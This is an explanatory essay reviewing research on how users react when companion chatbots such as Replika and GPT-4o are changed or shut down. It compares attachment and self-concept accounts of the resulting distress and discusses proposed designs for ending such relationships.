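The research on Replika, Soulmate and GPT-4o concerns changes that became famous because users were upset. Do and colleagues looked for what different kinds of changes have in common. Of their 30 events, 11 completely withdrew a service, character or model. Seven limited how much people could chat or how much of the conversation the service kept, and five limited what they could talk about. Four replaced the underlying model, two removed one way of reaching the chatbot, such as an iPhone app, and one, at Replika, removed a feature.

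Safety or regulation was a reason for the change in 15 of the 30 cases, money or company organisation in 11, and ordinary product development in 5. Companies gave adequate notice in only 10 cases. In 22, they offered users no concrete help with the change, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old version.

The researchers could date 19 of the events and find enough Reddit discussion of them to analyse. They collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Software checked each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The researchers also scored how emotionally intense and how positive or negative the language associated with grief was.

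Their statistical model estimates what a forum would have looked like without the change and compares this with what happened. In simplified form, for each day:

expected level = baseline + existing trend + adjustment for other forums + jump + change in trend

The jump and the change in trend apply only from the day of the event. The adjustment uses three forums, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, that the change should not have affected. If bad news made people across Reddit more anxious, for example, anxiety should also rise in the film forum.

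For anxiety, the estimated jump was 0.0966 on a logarithmic scale, which means the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by about 10%. If 5% of a forum's posts expressed anxiety before the change, that rise would bring the share to about 5.5%, or one extra post expressing anxiety in every 200.

The second column of the table gives the estimated change in odds for an average event. The third shows how much larger the jump was when a change removed or seriously restricted something users relied on to keep up the relationship, and the fourth shows how much larger it was when the company offered no help with the transition. A dash means the evidence did not meet the researchers' standard for reporting an effect.

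| Expression in posts | Average event | Extra if it interrupted the relationship | Extra if there was no transition help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% | – | – |
| Stress | +6% | +12% | – |
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% | +46% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35% | +49% |
| Depression | – | +10% | +8% |

The average effects are small, much smaller than one would guess from the Replika study, but the two results are compatible. The category of negative posts includes every complaint about the company, and most complaints don't express anxiety or suicidal thoughts. Do and colleagues also averaged over milder events than the removal of erotic roleplay.

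The third column is more informative because it suggests that users react to losing the relationship, not just to any change in the product. The researchers used announcements and news reports to judge what each change had interrupted, without looking at how users responded. They coded the update that made GPT-4o too flattering as leaving the relationship in place, because the same model was still there, but coded the removal of GPT-4o as an interruption. Under this scheme, a filter that blocks romantic conversation counts as an interruption even though the companion still answers.

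But these estimates are very imprecise because they depend on comparing 19 events that differed in many ways. The 95% interval for the extra rise in suicidal expression runs from about 10% to 91%. The intervals for the extra rises in stress and depression include zero, as does the interval for the average rise in suicidal expression. Do and colleagues reported these effects because their standard allowed up to about 5% of reported effects to be in the wrong direction, which is less strict than requiring each interval to exclude zero.

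The measured increase in suicidal expression may also partly reflect misclassification. Do and colleagues used software that earlier researchers had trained on posts from a forum for people considering suicide. It relies mainly on counts of words and short phrases typical of that forum, so it could mistake some expressions of grief for suicidal thinking. Banks found that many users describe losing a companion as a death, and #Keep4o users begged OpenAI not to "kill" a model. Such mistakes would be most common after changes that ended a relationship, which is where the study found the largest increase. Human readers could determine whether this happened by checking a few hundred of the posts, as De Freitas and colleagues did for Replika.

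The findings on grief are similarly puzzling. When a change interrupted the relationship, grief-related language became more intense but also more positive, although both results were imprecise. Users may have been writing fond farewells, which would fit the affectionate memories that De Freitas and colleagues found among the "joyful" Replika posts.

The choice of events probably makes the average effects look larger than those of a typical update. Do and colleagues included a change only if it cut off access to the companion completely or there was a record of users reacting badly. Companies adjust their models all the time, and most adjustments pass without protest. The study therefore estimates the effects of changes bad enough to be noticed, and it can't be used to estimate how often such changes happen.

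After the initial jump, the odds of a post expressing stress fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. At that rate, the increase would have been gone after about 15 days, roughly when the researchers stopped counting. Users may have recovered by then, or the most upset users may have given up on the companion and left the forum.

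## Whether users lose a partner or a part of themselves

Users' distress when a company changes or withdraws their companion chatbot might come from losing a partner that comforted them (the attachment account) or from losing traits, roles and abilities that they had only together with the chatbot (the overlap account).

Suppose the company behind Juno shuts it down and Anders is miserable for a month. If attachment explains his misery, he misses Juno most in the evenings and after bad days, and he wants it back. If overlap explains it, he no longer knows whether he is playful or good at writing difficult letters, because he was both mainly with Juno, though he may hardly miss Juno itself. He could also suffer both losses. They call for different help, since new company might console him if he misses Juno but do little if he is unsure what he is like.

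### How break-ups change the self-concept

The case for the overlap account comes from research on couples. Much of it measures self-concept clarity, which is how clear, consistent and stable a person's sense of self is.

Slotter, Gardner and Finkel (2010), in *Who am I without you?*, studied clarity in several ways. Asked whether their appearance, activities, friends, plans or values had changed after their last break-up, students reported moderate changes, according to Live Science's *Breakups Cloud Sense of Self, Study Finds*. Other students imagined the end of a current relationship, and the more committed they were, the more they expected to change. In a comparison of 76 online diaries, people who wrote about a break-up used words like "confuse" and "uncertain" more often than people who wrote about other events.

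Their best evidence comes from 69 first-year students in relationships, who filled in questionnaires every other week for six months. Twenty-six of them went through a break-up in that time, according to North by Northwestern, a campus magazine. These students' clarity fell when the relationship ended and kept falling in the following weeks, while it rose among the students who stayed together. The fall in clarity statistically accounted for the link between breaking up and later symptoms of depression, even after the researchers adjusted for how rejected the students felt. Feeling rejected is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the number of break-ups was small.

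*Losing a self-expanding relationship* (Lewandowski, Aron and colleagues, 2006) came closer to separating overlap from attachment. In two studies, people recalled a relationship that had recently ended. In a third, an experiment, the researchers prompted people to imagine the end of a current one. The more a relationship had expanded someone's self-concept, the more the self-concept shrank afterwards, even when the researchers held closeness constant. But two of the studies relied on memory, and someone who feels lost after a break-up may conclude in hindsight that the relationship had changed them a great deal.

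In *Facing a breakup*, Mason, Law and colleagues followed people for eight weeks and found that poor recovery of the self-concept came before poor wellbeing. This is evidence against another explanation, that unhappiness makes people unsure of everything, including themselves. In *With or without you?* (2018), Manvelian, Bourassa and colleagues studied 133 separated or divorced adults over five months and had judges rate how far each person seemed to have lost a sense of self. These ratings were associated with distress beyond what people reported about themselves, so the link doesn't arise only because sad people answer every question gloomily.

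These findings may not carry over to chatbots, because a break-up usually changes much else in a person's life. Someone who leaves a partner may also lose friends, a home, habits and long-term plans, and any of these losses could make him less sure who he is, even if the partners' self-concepts had not overlapped. A user who loses a chatbot usually loses little else. The overlap account therefore predicts a smaller effect for chatbots than for spouses. A fall in clarity among chatbot users would also be clearer evidence of overlap, because fewer other things would have changed.

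### The attachment account and its critics

De Freitas attributes the distress to attachment. He says that people who lose an attachment figure grieve and long to restore the relationship, and that users did both after the updates to Replika and ChatGPT. People who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to express poor mental health and a wish for the old version. He also suggests that updates can make users anxiously attached. People whose attachment figure responds only sometimes tend to worry about the relationship and seek more reassurance, and a companion that changes without warning could have the same effect.

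Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their colleagues reviewed 12 studies of chatbots and social robots. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they concluded the studies had not shown either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Under their strict definitions, attachment requires all four of the usual signs, including seeking closeness and distress at separation, while addiction requires something like loss of control, neglect of other priorities or persistence despite harm. Naming a chatbot, confiding in it or feeling supported by it is not enough for either.

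The review has weaknesses of its own. It is a narrative review that did not pool the studies' results, its 12 studies are not a complete set, and it covers work only up to 2025. The original records of the database search had not survived, so the team had to check and reconstruct its selection of studies. Still, the review's main criticism applies to De Freitas's argument. Nobody has shown all four signs of attachment in the same group of users, and he draws his evidence for them from different studies of different people. His evidence that users stay close to a companion includes interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked. His evidence that a companion serves as a base for exploring includes a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness app came to feel more connected to their university.

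The attachment account of distress could still be right despite this criticism, because it doesn't require full attachment. A man can grieve for a friend he went to for comfort even if the friendship never gave him the confidence to explore the world. The evidence for overlap would look even weaker by the same strict standard, since no one has yet tested companion users for trait confusion.

### When a changed companion counts as a lost one

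On the attachment account, users grieve after a shutdown because they have lost a partner. Some also grieve after an update, even though the companion still answers. The likely explanation is identity discontinuity, a user's perception that the changed companion is no longer the same individual.

Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes a theory of how people judge whether a companion is still the same after a change. It concerns AI systems with bodies, such as household robots, but much of it applies to chatbots. In this theory, users recognise a particular companion by its appearance, voice and movements, by its typical character and goals, and by its history and role in relation to them. They give some of these features more weight than others, and a strong match on one can make up for a mismatch on another. Their answer may be a clear yes, a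 clear no or something in between. They also consider how the change came about, including whether they took part in it.

This would explain why two users can disagree about the same update. If Anders recognises Juno mainly by its jokes, an update that makes it solemn could leave him with a different companion. If he recognises it by what it remembers about his late wife, a solemn Juno that keeps those memories is still the same companion to him, with a different tone. Ru presents these ideas as conjectures for others to test.

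De Freitas and colleagues tested part of the idea in two experiments that asked people to imagine an update to their own companion. In one, 320 users of companion apps read either that the companion thought and acted as before after the update, or that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time with it. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they would mourn and how far the companion had become someone else. Average mourning was about 8 when nothing had changed and 51 when the companion had turned cold.

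A statistical analysis attributed nearly all of this effect to identity discontinuity, but two features of the study weaken that evidence. Participants rated the companion's identity and their own grief on the same page, so the analysis can't show which judgement came first. The scenario also combined a change of character with a rejection. People are hurt when an old friend turns cold, and they may well say that he "isn't himself" without doubting that he is the same person.

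The other experiment, with 302 users, is more revealing because both updates were technical improvements. Some participants imagined that the companion had become much better at understanding language and staying on topic. Others imagined that it could now talk with more than 8,000 other people at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them, an idea the researchers took from the film *Her*. Both groups agreed that the companion had become more capable.

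| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.4 | 13.9 |
| Better understanding of language | 45.7 | 21.4 |
| In love with hundreds of other users | 57.2 | 40.0 |

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that updates cause mourning when users think they have damaged the relationship, whether or not the product has improved. The figures support this but also suggest that identity discontinuity is only part of the explanation. Better language skills raised discontinuity by 27 points and mourning by less than 8. Adding hundreds of rivals raised discontinuity by less than 12 more points but mourning by another 19. Much of the extra mourning probably came from jealousy or the thought of no longer being special to the companion, and both reactions fit the loss of a partner.

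A further study found that people thought a companion's identity changed less when it lost its facial expressions than when it became cold or stopped offering erotic roleplay. Another found that a change in the companion's identity led to more mourning among people who were more invested in the app, as judged by their subscription.

All of these experiments measured participants' views of who the companion had become, but not whether they felt less sure of who they themselves were. The results therefore support the attachment account over the idea that users are merely annoyed by a worse product, but not over the overlap account, which a few questions on self-concept clarity would have been enough to test.

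### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts predict that users will be upset, that those who felt closer to their companion will be more upset, and that many will want the old companion back. Their predictions differ on the points in the table.

| | If users lose a partner | If users lose part of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Main feeling | Longing for the companion | Uncertainty about what they are like |
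| Who suffers most | People who turned to it for comfort | People who had changed most through it |
| When it is worst | When they are lonely or upset | When they need a trait or skill they had with it |
| Effect of a kind but unfamiliar chatbot | Some relief | Little, unless it brings out the same traits |

Longing is a less reliable sign than it appears in the table. PsyPost's *Breakup-induced confusion about one's self-identity* describes a study in which people who were anxious about relationships were more likely to want an ex-partner back, partly because they were less sure who they were. Mason and colleagues found that people who still loved their former partner recovered their sense of self more slowly. So a user who longs for his old companion may want the companion back or want to be the person he was with it. Uncertainty about oneself is the more useful sign, because the attachment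 account gives less reason to expect it.

Most users who post about a loss write about the companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used a language model to pick out posts about endings from five Reddit communities and read roughly 800 of them. The most intense posts used words like "heartbroken" and "soulmate", and came from people who gave the companion a name and a gender. People who described it as a tool complained about the service.

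A few users' stories fit the overlap account better. One married man had played a prince protected by a female knight. He would prank her and run around, and he felt a freedom he didn't always feel in real life. After he uninstalled the app, he wrote that he felt empty and "broken". He missed the knight, but he had also lost the only place where he was a carefree prince. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, mentions "incompleteness" in people who can't access AI. Some researchers take this as a sign that AI matters to people's sense of self. But bereaved people also say they feel incomplete, and so might a person who can't work without a tool.

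On the whole, the posts favour the attachment account, but they are weaker evidence because researchers didn't look equally hard for both kinds of loss. Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied how users explained what had happened to their companions, and other teams counted expressions of sadness, anger or grief. Researchers could use the method from the study of online diaries to count expressions of self-doubt in the same forums before and after an update. They would also have to read the posts, since a user who writes "I'm so confused" after an update may only be confused about a change to the app's interface.

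No existing data show whether overlap or attachment scores better predict distress. The published surveys that measured overlap in companion users did not follow them through a loss, and most studies of real losses relied on posts by people whose overlap had not been measured. In PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use*, researchers measured emotional attachment to AI, but they related it to problematic use rather than to distress after a loss.

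Even if researchers had used the IOS scale, it would not distinguish between the two accounts, because it measures felt closeness, which matters under both. A better study would compare an attachment questionnaire with either a count of the traits that people say they gained through the companion or the me/not-me task. Announced shutdowns make such a study practical. When OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o, researchers could have tested users before the date and again a month after it. If comfort-seeking predicted who suffered and trait confusion did not improve the prediction, that would be strong evidence against the overlap account.

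### Getting the old companion back

The remedies that companies and users have tried are another test of what people lost, because a remedy should work only if it replaces that. Replika eventually let its earlier users go back to their original companions. De Freitas and colleagues included the same offer in their experiment on coldness, telling half the participants that the company would let them return to the companion as it was before the update.

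The offer lowered mourning for a cold companion from 51 to 39, but people were still far more upset than those whose companion hadn't changed. The researchers had predicted that the offer would soften people's grief once they saw the companion as lost. The data better supported the explanation that people who could go back were less inclined to think they had lost it in the first place. The researchers chose this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs another test.

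When nothing had changed, the offer of a way back raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change. Companies would do well to make the offer only when something has changed.

This result fits the attachment account, but it also fits overlap, because a user who gets the old companion back also regains the company in which he was playful. Only a long absence would distinguish the two accounts. If Anders got Juno back after a year, he would have his friend again at once, but traits that had faded from disuse might take months to return.

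### Moving the companion to another model

Users who can't get the old companion back often try to rebuild it elsewhere. Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed nearly 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit community for people in such relationships. Participants found the company's changes more disruptive than pressure from friends, online communities or public opinion. To preserve their companions, they wrote instructions for how the companions should behave or moved them to another company's model.

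Users who move a companion usually take along a description of its character, exported chats or a summary of its memories. One user in the posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues read managed to "partially 'reincarnate'" a companion on Gemini. Another expected a newer model to have all of GPT-4o's memories, but thought its characters "wouldn't be the same beings I made those memories with". Similarly, Ru cites an experiment on moving an artificial character between bodies, in which shared memory alone didn't convince people that it was the same individual.

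On the attachment account, moving a companion succeeds if the user accepts the new version as the old companion, whereas on the overlap account it succeeds if he can be the same person with the new version, even if he regards it as an impostor. For example, Anders might joke with a rebuilt Juno exactly as before while thinking of it as an actor playing Juno. Researchers could ask people who have moved a companion whether it is still the same individual and whether they are still themselves with it, then check which answer is more closely linked to feeling better, but nobody seems to have done so.

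Trying to restore a companion can also prolong the distress. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who thought they could reverse the loss often kept trying. One user repeatedly loaded archived conversations into a new chat, watched the companion "glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to a "cyclical sequence of pain". People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. The researchers explain this as ambiguous loss, in which a person cannot confirm whether someone is gone, as happens to families of missing people. This is a serious drawback of offering restoration, because the possibility of it lowers mourning in a five-minute experiment but could keep a real user hoping for months.

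### Notice, farewells and planned endings

An alternative is to make the ending clear. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that companions can harm users partly because the relationships have no natural endpoint and a company can discontinue the product. Human relationships often have occasions for parting, such as the end of school or a move to another city, but a user of a companion app may have none until the company sends a shutdown notice.

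Poonsiriwong and colleagues say that no major companion platform has designed a deliberate ending, and they have mocked up screens showing what one might look like. The companion appears as a cloud, which people already expect to form and disperse. When the user has made progress, for example by contacting a friend despite feeling anxious, the app invites him to consider finishing. In another version, the companion proposes the ending. Users can then review what they have learned and take part in a shared ceremony to acknowledge that the companion mattered but was not real. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, the paper also recommends advance notice of changes, a gradual "sunset mode" and chat records that users can read and keep.

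The researchers offer these screens as a starting point for discussion, so there is no evidence yet that they help. They based the screens on the observation that users who ended a relationship themselves seemed to reach closure more easily, but people who choose to leave are probably readier to leave. The paper is also inconsistent on this point, because its overview of common patterns lists repeated attempts at repair as a frequent response even when users had chosen the ending. The man who played the prince still felt broken after making the decision himself.

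Users who believed that a companion had changed or left of its own accord rarely tried to get it back, so they might be less likely to try after a farewell from the companion than after a notice from the company. But such a farewell also risks feeling like rejection by someone they love, which is close to the scenario that raised mourning from 8 to 51.

If users lose a partner, a good ending should give them time to say goodbye and help them find comfort elsewhere, preferably from people. Users who lose part of themselves also need help working out what they gained with the companion and whether they can keep it. Research on separated couples offers some support for this kind of help. Larson and Sbarra (2015) had one group of people speak about their break-up and answer questions every three weeks for nine weeks, while another group did so only at the beginning and end. The first group reported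 less loss of self and less loneliness. In earlier research, recently divorced people who were asked to write about the end of their marriage as a coherent story also reported less loss of self than people who wrote about it without that guidance.

Some of the proposed screens would help with both kinds of loss. In one, the cloud tells the user that the skills he has practised "leave with you, not with me". That is sensible for a user who has learned to start conversations, but it may be poor advice for others. Slotter, Emery and Luchies (2014) had people imagine the end of their relationship, and those who kept traits they had acquired through their partner were less clear about who they were. Users may find it harder to keep a trait that constantly reminds them of a lost partner than to lose the trait as well.

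The effect might differ for real losses, and it surely depends on the trait. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read posts by a user who had realised with a companion's help that they were transgender, and had found the confidence to come out and begin transitioning. The user then ended the relationship because they didn't want to waste their new life "hiding in a digital space". Leaving hurt, they wrote, but they didn't want to give up what they had learned about themselves.
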